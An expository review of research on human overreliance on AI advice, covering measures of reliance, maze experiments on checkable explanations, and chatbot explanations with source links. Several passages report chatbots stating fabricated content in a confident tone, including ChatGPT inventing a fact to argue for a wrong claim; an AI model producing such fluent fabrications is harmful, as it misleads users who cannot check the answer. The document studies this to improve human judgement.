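# Whether explanations, factuality fine-tuning and output policies reduce overreliance on AI

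## What overreliance is and how it is measured

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting a wrong AI output or handing over a decision that a person should have kept. For example, a programmer might paste in suggested code that has a security flaw, or a doctor might adopt a mistaken AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. As early as 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from its disuse, which is relying on it too little. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have widened the problem because people now ask them about health, work and private life, and they answer in fluent prose whether or not the content is right.

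The harm caused by overreliance is hard to estimate. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database and found that overreliance accounted for a sustained share of them between 2015 and 2025. Three language models classified the reports by unanimous vote, and reported incidents are not a random sample of AI use. The researchers concede that the known cases of harm from LLMs are often isolated, which they attribute partly to the lack of valid ways to measure overreliance.

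Developers have tried to reduce overreliance by changing what the AI says or shows. They add explanations or sources, hoping that users will check the answer themselves. They fine-tune models for factual accuracy, training them further with a reward for claims that pass a fact check, so that users see fewer errors. They also set output policies, which are rules that make a model add a disclaimer, express uncertainty, refuse, or refer the user to a professional. These policies are meant to make users hesitate before accepting an answer, or to avoid giving them one.

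### The four possible outcomes

When a user receives an output that is either right or wrong, and either accepts or rejects it, four things can happen.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a paper on explanations of AI advice, gives this as one common definition of appropriate reliance and notes that the field has not settled on it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) use a stricter definition, under which a person relies appropriately only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The 200 participants in their study did not meet this standard. On either definition, users improve only when they get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.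 This ability, called discrimination, is different from a user's general willingness to accept outputs.

Trust is an attitude towards the system, whereas reliance is what the user does with the output. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice anyway because it is the best option available. Conversely, someone who generally trusts an adviser may still reject a particular recommendation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

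*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants' scores on a trust scale correlated with following the AI's recommendation at r = .425, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. So if users report more scepticism after reading a warning, that is weak evidence that they will accept fewer errors.

### Why a fall in accepted errors is not enough

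Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Users accept 95% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, and when they reject an answer, their own is right half the time. They accept 76 right answers and 14 wrong ones, and get 5 of the remaining 10 right themselves, for a total of 81. Checking the AI's answers therefore gains them only one more right answer than the 80 they would have had by accepting everything.

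Two hypothetical interventions each cut users' acceptance of wrong answers from 70% to 50%. Users still accept 93% of right answers under intervention A, but only 70% under intervention B.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answers rejected | Users' own right answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 76 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 81% |
| Intervention A | 74.4 | 10 | 15.6 | 7.8 | 82.2% |
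| Intervention B | 56 | 10 | 34 | 17 | 73% |

Measured only by accepted errors, A and B are equally successful, but B leaves users well below the accuracy they would get by accepting every AI answer. The AI's right answers outnumber its wrong ones by four to one, so when users' own answers are right half the time, a one-point drop in acceptance of right answers cancels the benefit of a four-point drop in acceptance of wrong ones. B only makes users less willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. On these figures, B beats no intervention once users' own answers are right more than five times in six, so it would help experts but make people who consult an AI because they do not know the answer less accurate.

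Final accuracy can mislead too, in the other direction, because it can rise without people judging the advice any better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people AI advice on whether used cars were overpriced, which was set to be right on 75% of listings. Participants who saw only the overall verdict decided correctly 61.8% of the time. Those who also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with a written explanation for each, reached 66.9%. Acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, which is roughly what would happen if people just agreed with the AI more often. Neither group matched the 75% that accepting every verdict would have produced. The fall in rejections is less certain than the rise in acceptance, because the differences between the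 experiment's four conditions on wrong advice were not statistically significant (p = .218).

Schoeffer and colleagues make the same point with a small calculation. Suppose an AI gives ten recommendations, seven of them right. A person who follows only the seven right ones gets a perfect score. A person who follows four of the right ones and all three wrong ones scores 40%, despite also following seven recommendations.

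### Separating discrimination from reluctance

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, gives separate measures of discrimination and of the general tendency to accept or reject. If H is the share of right outputs that users accept and F is the share of wrong outputs that they accept, discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F) and the general tendency is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. A negative c means that users lean towards accepting.

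In the example above, d′ starts at 1.12. Intervention A raises it to 1.48, and Intervention B lowers it to 0.52. Under B, users become more reluctant to accept answers and also a little worse at telling them apart, as the gap between their two acceptance rates shrinks from 25 percentage points to 20. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that evaluations based only on accuracy and agreement do not reveal such shifts in how much evidence people demand.

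In some settings, people rely on AI too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. They were poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, but they also took too little advice from systems that were, on average, more accurate than they were. A general warning against trusting the AI would probably have made their decisions worse. However, these systems mostly chose between two labels, and people may be less reluctant to accept a chatbot's written answers.

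### The measures in use

Acceptance rates alone can overstate reliance, because a user who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer without it. Many researchers therefore ask participants to answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. One measure is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the number of times users switch to the AI's answer divided by the number of times they initially disagreed with it. It measures the advice's influence regardless of whether the advice was good.

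Schemmer and colleagues therefore split it in two. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people changed to the right answer when they had started out wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which people kept their answer when they had started out right and the AI was wrong. They tested both measures on people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, which was borderline significant (p = .05), while relative self-reliance hardly changed (71.9% against 69.5%). Average trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change.

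Schoeffer and colleagues point out that the answer-first procedure differs from many real decisions, which include no independent judgement before the AI's, and that people may cling to their first guess once they have made one. Answering first is also a method designers use to reduce overreliance, so the procedure may suppress some of the overreliance it is supposed to measure. Most of the laboratory evidence carries this risk. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, and in 20 of them people decided before they saw the advice. Twenty of the 22 also relied on novices, mostly lay people or crowd workers. Thirteen reported overreliance as a separate figure and only eight did so for underreliance, although some of the others captured underreliance through relative AI reliance.

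All these measures are harder to apply to chatbots, which Ibrahim and colleagues attribute to the way people use them. A conversation has no single moment when the user accepts the advice, and an early suggestion can influence everything the user writes afterwards. An answer may be partly right, so a user may sensibly accept one claim and reject another. Questions about a relationship or a career may have no correct answer to score against.

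They propose three remedies. The first is to measure adoption in more detail, for instance by how much of the AI's wording survives into the user's final text and how that changes from turn to turn. The second is to judge outcomes instead of outputs, so that overreliance means relying on the model and failing to get the result one wanted. This definition would count a person who followed excellent advice but was unlucky as overreliant. The third is to record behaviour around the answer, such as whether users open the sources or ask follow-up questions, and to plant errors in controlled studies to see who catches them.

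Even when a question has a right answer, measured overreliance depends heavily on what participants can do instead of accepting the AI's answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) first asked pilot participants whether claims were true or false, and found that they often read the evidence and ignored the AI. In the main experiment, participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. Rejecting the prediction therefore meant postponing a verdict, which is much easier than choosing one's own answer over the AI's.

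### Fluency and reasoning

None of these measures shows whether the user thought about the problem. A user can accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones by working carefully or by following a crude rule that happens to suit the task. The phrase "substitution of performance for reasoning" refers to the worry that a good performance by the AI takes the place of reasoning, and covers two different failures.

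One failure is to take polished, confident prose as a sign of sound reasoning. Ibrahim and colleagues describe users who confuse stylistic polish with reliability, which LLMs encourage by stating fabricated content in the same assured tone as facts. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who receive long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic. This leads to overreliance whenever the fluent answer is wrong.

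The other is to let the answer replace one's own thinking. The user may have no view about how the AI reached its answer, but doesn't work on the question because they already have an answer. This is easier when the user agrees with the AI. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who shared an AI's conclusion examined its reasoning less. Some researchers coined the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues use "overdependence" for the habit of substituting the machine's processes for one's own judgement and learning, and note that it can arise without overreliance.

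Greater accuracy affects the two failures differently. If the AI in the example got 90 answers right instead of 80 and users behaved exactly as before, the number of wrong answers they accepted would halve, from 14 to 7, but they would still accept 70% of the wrong answers. Their final score would be 89.25, slightly below the 90 they would get by accepting every answer, so checking would now lower their score.

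If an AI were never wrong, the bottom row of the two-by-two table would be empty, because there would be no errors to accept. Overreliance in the ordinary sense would disappear, except for decisions that a person ought to keep for reasons unrelated to mistakes, such as legal responsibility. Treating fluency as evidence of accuracy would no longer lead anyone to a false belief. But a user who accepted everything this AI produced would score 100%, possibly without having reasoned about any of the questions.

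Whether losing a skill to automation matters depends on the skill. Few people regret doing less mental arithmetic because of calculators. Ibrahim and colleagues partly accept the comparison with LLMs, but note that calculators are reliable, the skill they replace is narrow, and errors usually do little harm. They argue that LLMs are not yet reliable and may weaken critical reasoning and judgement in general. Even a perfectly accurate LLM could still weaken these broad skills. If a more capable LLM still makes errors, they are harder to spot, and the people who must spot them may be out of practice.

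Any change to an AI's output can be judged by whether users got better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and by whether they reasoned more. The first requires acceptance rates for both right and wrong outputs, since either rate alone can improve when users simply become less or more willing to accept any output. The second requires evidence of what users did before they accepted the answer, or of what they could still work out after the AI was removed, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether they reasoned more.

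## Maze experiments on explanations that are easy to check

In early studies, people who saw an AI's explanations made more accurate decisions than people working alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in the studies they reviewed was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it more often would raise their scores. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with help from an AI that scored 87% by itself, so they would have done better by accepting every verdict.

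The researchers therefore ran a test in which blindly agreeing with the AI would not improve accuracy. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT. A baseline group saw the AI's answer and confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a human-written argument of up to two sentences for the LSAT.

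The explanations did not make people more accurate overall. On the beer reviews, the baseline group scored 89%, and people who also saw the words supporting the AI's answer scored 88%. These supporting explanations helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong on the beer reviews and the LSAT, but on the book reviews they helped even when the AI was wrong. Participants often liked explanations that did not improve their scores. On the LSAT, 63% of people whose explanations were adapted to the AI's confidence called its assistance useful, compared with 45% of the baseline group, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

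### Overreliance as a choice

Over the next few years, other researchers also found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. Some blamed biases that are hard to avoid, such as a tendency to anchor on the AI's suggestions. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, thought this was too pessimistic. They suggested that people may check the AI when checking seems worth the effort. For example, people rarely send a suggested auto-reply to an important email from their boss. Most explanations, however, may not make checking easier.

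On this account, a user can solve the problem alone, check the AI's explanation, or accept the answer unchecked. The user picks the option that seems to offer the best trade-off between effort and the chance of being right, usually without consciously working it out.

Vasconcelos and colleagues make this argument in words, and a little algebra shows what it implies. Suppose a right answer is worth R to the user, and the user thinks the AI is right with probability p. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort and earns pR on average. If solving and checking both reliably lead to the right answer, solving earns R − s and checking earns R − k, where s and k are the effort each takes, measured in the same units as R. The user will choose whichever takes less effort, provided that effort is less than (1 − p)R, the average loss from accepting blindly. If p is 80% and a right answer pays 50 cents,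 this threshold is 10 cents' worth of effort.

An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only when solving takes more effort than the threshold and checking takes less. If solving is easy, people solve the problem themselves and there is little overreliance to remove. If both solving and checking are hard, they accept the AI's answer and ignore the explanation. The threshold also falls as the AI improves. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, it drops from 10 cents to 1 cent, so an explanation has to be ten times easier to check before people will check it.

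A maze on a 50×50 grid with the AI's path highlighted meets these conditions. Solving the maze means following corridors into dead ends and backing out, but a user can check the AI's answer without working out a route, by tracing the highlighted path and looking for a place where it crosses a wall. If it crosses one, the AI's route is impossible; otherwise, the exit is right.

An LSAT question with a written rationale doesn't meet these conditions. To check the rationale, the user has to read it as well as the passage and compare the four options, which is already most of the work of answering the question. A wrong rationale also has no error as easy to spot as a maze path that crosses a wall. Bansal and colleagues wrote supporting arguments for every option in the same tone and with similar concision, so the wrong options had plausible arguments too.

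### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account on 731 people across five studies. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was real. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right on 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people solved alone in pilot studies. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path ran through a wall. The study measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, which would be 25% for someone choosing exits at random.

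The mazes were 10×10, 25×25 or 50×50. In the first study, 340 people saw the suggestion either alone or with its path highlighted. Another 170 people then got the path as a written list of steps, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze themselves. In another study, 114 people solved the largest mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

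| Comparison | Maze | Reduction in overreliance (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of suggestion alone | 10×10 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Highlighted path instead of suggestion alone | 25×25 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Highlighted path instead of suggestion alone | 50×50 | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Highlighted path instead of written path | 25×25 | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
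| Highlighted path instead of written path | 50×50 | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| 50-cent bonus instead of 1 cent | 50×50 | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
| Highlighted path instead of suggestion alone, with bonuses | 50×50 | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

Vasconcelos and colleagues do not state the unit of these estimates, which look like differences in log-odds. If they are, a reduction of 1.74 would mean that someone who accepts half of the AI's wrong suggestions would instead accept about 15% of them.

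Most of the results fit the account. Highlighting did not clearly reduce overreliance in the smallest mazes, where people could easily find the exit themselves, but it reduced it substantially in the biggest ones. Written paths were no better than no explanation at any size, although they contained the same information as the highlighted ones. Higher pay also reduced overreliance, but by less than highlighting did, even though the bonus was fifty times larger. The results for the 25×25 mazes fit less well. People accepted far more wrong suggestions there than in the small mazes, which left plenty of room for highlighting to help, but the interval for its effect includes zero. The researchers suggest that these mazes were still not hard enough.

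Final accuracy also rose in the largest mazes when people saw the highlighted path. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it suggests that people got better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones instead of merely rejecting more.

The remaining study, with 76 people, measured how many credits participants would give up for an explanation. They chose between doing a maze with the suggestion alone for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits, and the study adjusted the lower offer based on their choices until it settled. They gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in the medium mazes than in the easy ones, and about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for a written one. In the medium mazes, 19 credits were worth just under two cents. So people placed more value on the explanations that saved them the most work, but the differences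 were small.

In an exploratory study in the paper, 15 people saw 50×50 mazes in which the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion, an overreliance rate of zero. Each person saw only three wrong suggestions, or 45 in all. If people accepted 5% of wrong suggestions and the 45 decisions were independent, there would still be about a 10% chance of seeing no overreliance. A larger problem is that a program that can colour the path where it crosses a wall has already detected that the answer is wrong, and could withhold the answer or try again. Another 16 people saw a path that stopped at the wall, and their results did not differ clearly from those of people who saw ordinary highlighting.

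Before turning to mazes, the researchers registered two similar studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text, with the AI's answer highlighted. The text was one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard one. They stopped both studies early because no large effect appeared, which they attribute to even five paragraphs being quick to skim. Many participants in the hard version reported skimming or searching for key words, which is consistent with this explanation. Still, the clearest evidence for explanations comes from a puzzle the researchers adopted after a more realistic task showed no large effect.

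The explanations were also unusually good, because they always showed the AI's full route and every error was visible on it. Most explanations of AI decisions show only which inputs had the most weight, and a decision can be wrong even when those inputs look sensible.

### Why explanations helped on easy biographies

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the maze results. Two hundred people read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and for about half the participants it also highlighted the words that counted most for and against its suggestion. The AI was right on 14 of the 19 biographies that each participant judged with its help. These explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when the biographies were easy but not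 when they were hard.

Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If a is the share of people who chose the most popular profession, the difficulty score is 1 − (a − 0.2)/0.8. It is 0 when everyone chooses the same profession and 1 when choices are split evenly among the five professions. The table shows how often a typical participant chose the AI's wrong answer, calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

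| Difficulty score | Without AI | AI suggestion alone | AI suggestion with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Above 0.5 | 51% | 74% | 77% |

In their main model, the effect of explanations changed with difficulty (p = .039) and switched from helpful to harmful at a score of about 0.5, where about 60% of unaided people agree on an answer. This evidence is weaker than the maze evidence because the two AI groups did not differ significantly within any band of difficulty. The researchers also analysed only the biographies on which the AI was wrong, so people who saw highlights may also have rejected more correct suggestions.

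Difficulty means something different in the two experiments. A big maze takes longer to solve than a small one, but anyone with enough patience can find the definite answer. Hard biographies are hard because they support more than one answer, and they take no longer to read than easy ones. In one of the easiest, a woman "began her teaching career" at an elementary school and the AI called her a professor. One of the hardest describes a woman with a psychology degree who was a professor of public policy for ten years. The AI called her a professor too, but the official answer was psychologist, which a reader could not have worked out with more effort.

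The explanations differ too, because a highlighted path lets users test the answer against the walls of the maze, while highlighted words only show what influenced the AI. To check the AI's answer, readers of the highlighted words still need their own idea of the right one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people have such an idea for easy decisions but not for hard ones. The account of Vasconcelos and colleagues fits this half of the result if the difficulty of checking includes the knowledge it requires. On a hard biography, the explanation doesn't make checking any easier, because the reader cannot check at all.

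This account fits the benefit on easy biographies less well. It implies that explanations add little when people can easily solve the problem themselves, as Zhang and colleagues expected before they ran the experiment. But people who saw only the AI's suggestion chose its wrong answer on 21% of the easy biographies, against 4% without AI, so many of them weren't using what they knew. They earned a bonus of one penny per correct answer, which made careful reading barely worthwhile, and a few highlighted words may have been enough to draw attention to an obvious mistake. This interpretation is plausible, but it was made after the results were known. Unless researchers measure the effort of solving and checking separately, for instance by timing people, they can explain almost any result by adjusting their assumptions about that effort.

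The book reviews in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues show a similar pattern. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that unaided people usually judged correctly, and supporting explanations raised accuracy on those mistakes by 5%. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, where the explanations did harm, unaided people were less likely to be right when the AI was wrong.

### Explanations that change trust and responsibility

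The effort of checking can explain why an explanation that is laborious to check has no effect, as with the written paths through the maze, but not why an explanation would make people accept more errors than they would with no explanation, as on the beer reviews and the LSAT. For that, the explanation has to change something else in the user's calculation. If it makes the AI seem more competent, the user's estimate of p rises and checking looks less worthwhile. If it makes the AI seem responsible for the decision, being right matters less to the user, so R falls. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust out of their experiments by not naming the AI, not disclosing its accuracy and not telling people during the main task whether they were right.

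Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for both effects. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and to reconsider after seeing an AI's answer. The AI also showed 102 of them how much features of the car had pushed its answer one way or the other. The researchers tampered with the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time. On average, participants switched from right to wrong on 1.0 of the twelve cars and from wrong to right on 0.6, so the advice reduced their scores by about 0.4 correct answers.

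Afterwards, participants rated how well they understood the AI's reasoning, how competent it was and how far it was responsible for the outcome. People who had seen explanations felt that they understood the AI better. In the researchers' statistical model, this feeling was linked to harmful switches in opposing ways:

- The direct link was negative (−0.255), which the researchers interpret as closer scrutiny of the advice.
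- People who felt they understood the AI also thought it more competent, and this went with more harmful switches (0.211).
- They also held the AI more responsible for the outcome, which went with more harmful switches as well (0.217).

The links add up to 0.173, so people who felt they understood the AI better were, on balance, more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

These figures are suggestive at best, because the researchers randomized only the explanations and measured trust and responsibility after the task, when people who had often followed the AI may have wanted to justify doing so. The link to closer scrutiny is especially uncertain. The researchers didn't measure scrutiny, and the raw correlation between feeling that one understood the AI and switching to wrong answers was positive (0.139). It became negative only when they controlled for trust and responsibility, and trust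 was highly correlated with perceived understanding (0.774). The correlation between receiving explanations and switching to wrong answers was 0.105, too small to distinguish from chance among 200 people.

Still, the experiment points to a gap in the account. Feature contributions don't help much with checking a car's price, because judging them requires knowing roughly what the car is worth. An explanation like this can make an AI look thorough without making its errors easier to find, in which case nothing offsets the effects of trust and shifted responsibility.

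### Everyday answers that are cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations improve reliance only when they let people verify the answer. This idea also gives a rough way to sort everyday chatbot answers, although none of these experiments tested them.

| AI answer | Cheap check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A solution to an equation | Put the number back into the equation | Other solutions |
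| A spreadsheet formula | Try it on a few rows with known results | Unusual entries |
| An answer about a long contract, with the clause quoted | Find the clause and read it | Another clause that overrides it |
| A summary of a long report | None, beyond spot checks | Whatever the summary left out |
| A likely diagnosis, with reasons | See whether the reasons match the symptoms | Another illness that fits better |

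The equation is most like the maze, because substituting the answer back in takes seconds, doesn't require knowing how to solve the equation, and shows for certain whether the answer is right. The contract is more like the abandoned Wikipedia task, so a quoted clause should help more with a forty-page contract than with a one-page contract that the user could skim anyway. Program code falls in between, because running it quickly exposes many errors, but every test the user thinks to try can miss a security flaw.

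The diagnosis is closer to the LSAT. A patient can confirm that every symptom on the AI's list is real and still not know whether a doctor would draw the same conclusion. Checking the reasoning takes medical knowledge, which is what the patient was asking the AI for. Even people with that knowledge may lack the time. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians said they were too busy to examine explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation.

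## Chatbot answers with explanations and source links

Chatbots usually add a few sentences arguing that their answer is right, and many now add links to web pages. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how these explanations and links affect people who are looking up facts.

They began by watching 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Each person had a general question, a health or legal question and a maths problem. They could send ChatGPT as many messages as they liked and open any sources it offered, but could not search the web themselves. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants agreed with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13, and they agreed with it in nine of those. When participants repeated the questions with suggested prompts, such as asking for sources or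 telling ChatGPT that it was wrong, they changed only three of 47 answers, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

Participants relied more on answers with fuller explanations. Nine of the 16 also took the explanations to be at least roughly how ChatGPT had reached its answers, although such text only argues that an answer is right and may not match what the model did. (The same doubt applies to reasoning traces, the text that some models generate before answering.)

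People became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself. When it dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006, one participant questioned it for three more rounds and reached the right answer. Sources also helped, and people had checked them in seven of the 11 cases where they answered correctly although ChatGPT was wrong. In one of these seven cases, the participant had accepted an answer about grains of rice on a Go board until a source showed that ChatGPT had the board's size wrong.

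### An experiment with a fictional chatbot

Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Theta's answers were either right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without three source links. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so Theta was right half the time. The researchers did not tell participants how often Theta was right or whether their own answers were right.

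The researchers wrote 32 questions with two possible answers, based on children's books of odd facts. To make the task hard, they kept only the 12 that fewer than half of 50 pilot participants got right. They used ChatGPT to write explanations for both the right and the wrong answers, and the AI search engine Perplexity to find the links. The linked pages were all real and relevant, and their information was mostly accurate.

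| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and source links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of participants' accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong.

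Without links, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 4.6 points, but the two effects did not differ significantly. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well Theta had justified each answer. With an explanation but no links, the average was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so people could not tell a good justification from a bad one. When Theta was wrong, an explanation cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

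When answers had no explanations, links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points, which was not significant by itself, and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points. The difference between these effects was significant (p = .002), so links improved discrimination. Without links, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions on which intuition misleads. With links, they accepted right answers more often, and d′ rose from −0.33 to 0.15. Discrimination was still very poor, and participants barely beat the 50% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

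People rejected wrong answers most often when they saw links without an explanation. But if the acceptance rates in the table stayed the same, people would make more accurate decisions with both links and an explanation than with links alone once the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, they would decide correctly 74% of the time with both and 69% with links alone. These figures are rough, because the acceptance rates would probably change if people learned that the chatbot was so accurate.

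### Explanations compared with passages from Wikipedia

An earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), compared explanations with the evidence behind them. In five groups of 16, 80 crowd workers judged whether claims were true. Other crowd workers had written the claims to fool people. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and gave a verdict with an explanation. It was right on 78% of the claims.

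People checking claims scored an average of 59% with no help, 73% with the passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people did much worse with the explanation than with the passages.

| What participants saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
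|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong about a claim, people who read its explanation did worse than they would have by guessing. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed the errors. Many said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

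Showing the passages next to the explanation didn't clearly help. People took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than with the passages alone, which suggests that they read the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they scored only 43%, compared with 35% with the explanation alone and 54% with the passages alone. The improvement over the explanation alone was not significant, though with 16 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit.

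Reading ChatGPT's arguments both for and against a claim made people more accurate when its usual explanation was wrong and less accurate when that explanation was right. Both differences were statistically significant. ChatGPT could argue persuasively for the wrong side by inventing a fact. For example, it ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins instead of fifth.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

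A wrong explanation sometimes contradicts itself, which can reveal the error. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction that nobody had added on purpose, including one about whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil.

| | Right version | Wrong version |
|---|---|---|
| Theta's answer | No | Yes |
| Population of Brazil | About 213 million | About 213 million |
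| Population of South America | About 440 million | About 430 million |
| Brazil's share, from these figures | 48% | 50% |

A reader can reject the wrong version using only the information in it. In another case, Theta answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent (p = .002). Kim and colleagues did not experimentally vary the contradictions, which occurred on three questions, so the difference may partly reflect those questions. But Si and colleagues similarly found that when people who saw only an explanation rejected a wrong verdict, the most common reason was that ChatGPT had contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). For example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts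 and been buried in New York, then reported that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and been buried in the Bronx.

Still, participants accepted about seven in ten of Theta's self-contradictory answers. Checking the answer about Brazil takes one division, which is about as little effort as tracing a highlighted path through a maze. However, participants earned $3.75 whether or not they answered correctly, so on the cost-benefit account they had little reason to check. Contradictions are also an unreliable safeguard, because they only appear when a model makes a mistake and then states the right facts. If a model made up a population figure that fit its wrong answer, there would be no contradiction to notice.

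Kim and colleagues suggest automatically detecting and highlighting contradictions, which might help users who read quickly. But the same check could make the chatbot try again before the user sees the answer, just as the check that turned the maze path blue after it crossed a wall could have been used to correct the path.

### Whether people open the sources

Participants in the Theta experiment opened at least one link in about 26% of the cases that included links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened one every time. The rate was much higher in the think-aloud study, at about 64%, but those participants were on a video call with a researcher and may have wanted to appear careful.

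In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) observed how people check a chatbot's answers in a more natural setting. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot whose first answer was right on three of them. Participants could open a Google search with a button next to the chatbot or use any other site or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

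People tended to check either everything or nothing. Eighty-two participants visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions, while 63 never did. Only 13% neither sent the chatbot a message nor opened another page. Participants knew that an extension they had installed was tracking their browsing, so they may have checked more than they ordinarily would.

Whether the chatbot was right made no significant difference to whether people checked its answers, and their attitudes mattered more. People with more trust in chatbots were less likely to visit other sites or AI tools and more likely to check an answer by questioning the study's own chatbot, which had produced it. People were also more likely to visit websites when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. That is sensible if they can judge difficulty, but it also led them to reject right answers.

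Only 1% of the non-AI pages that people visited came from links the chatbot supplied. Even people who checked every answer nearly always checked them elsewhere.

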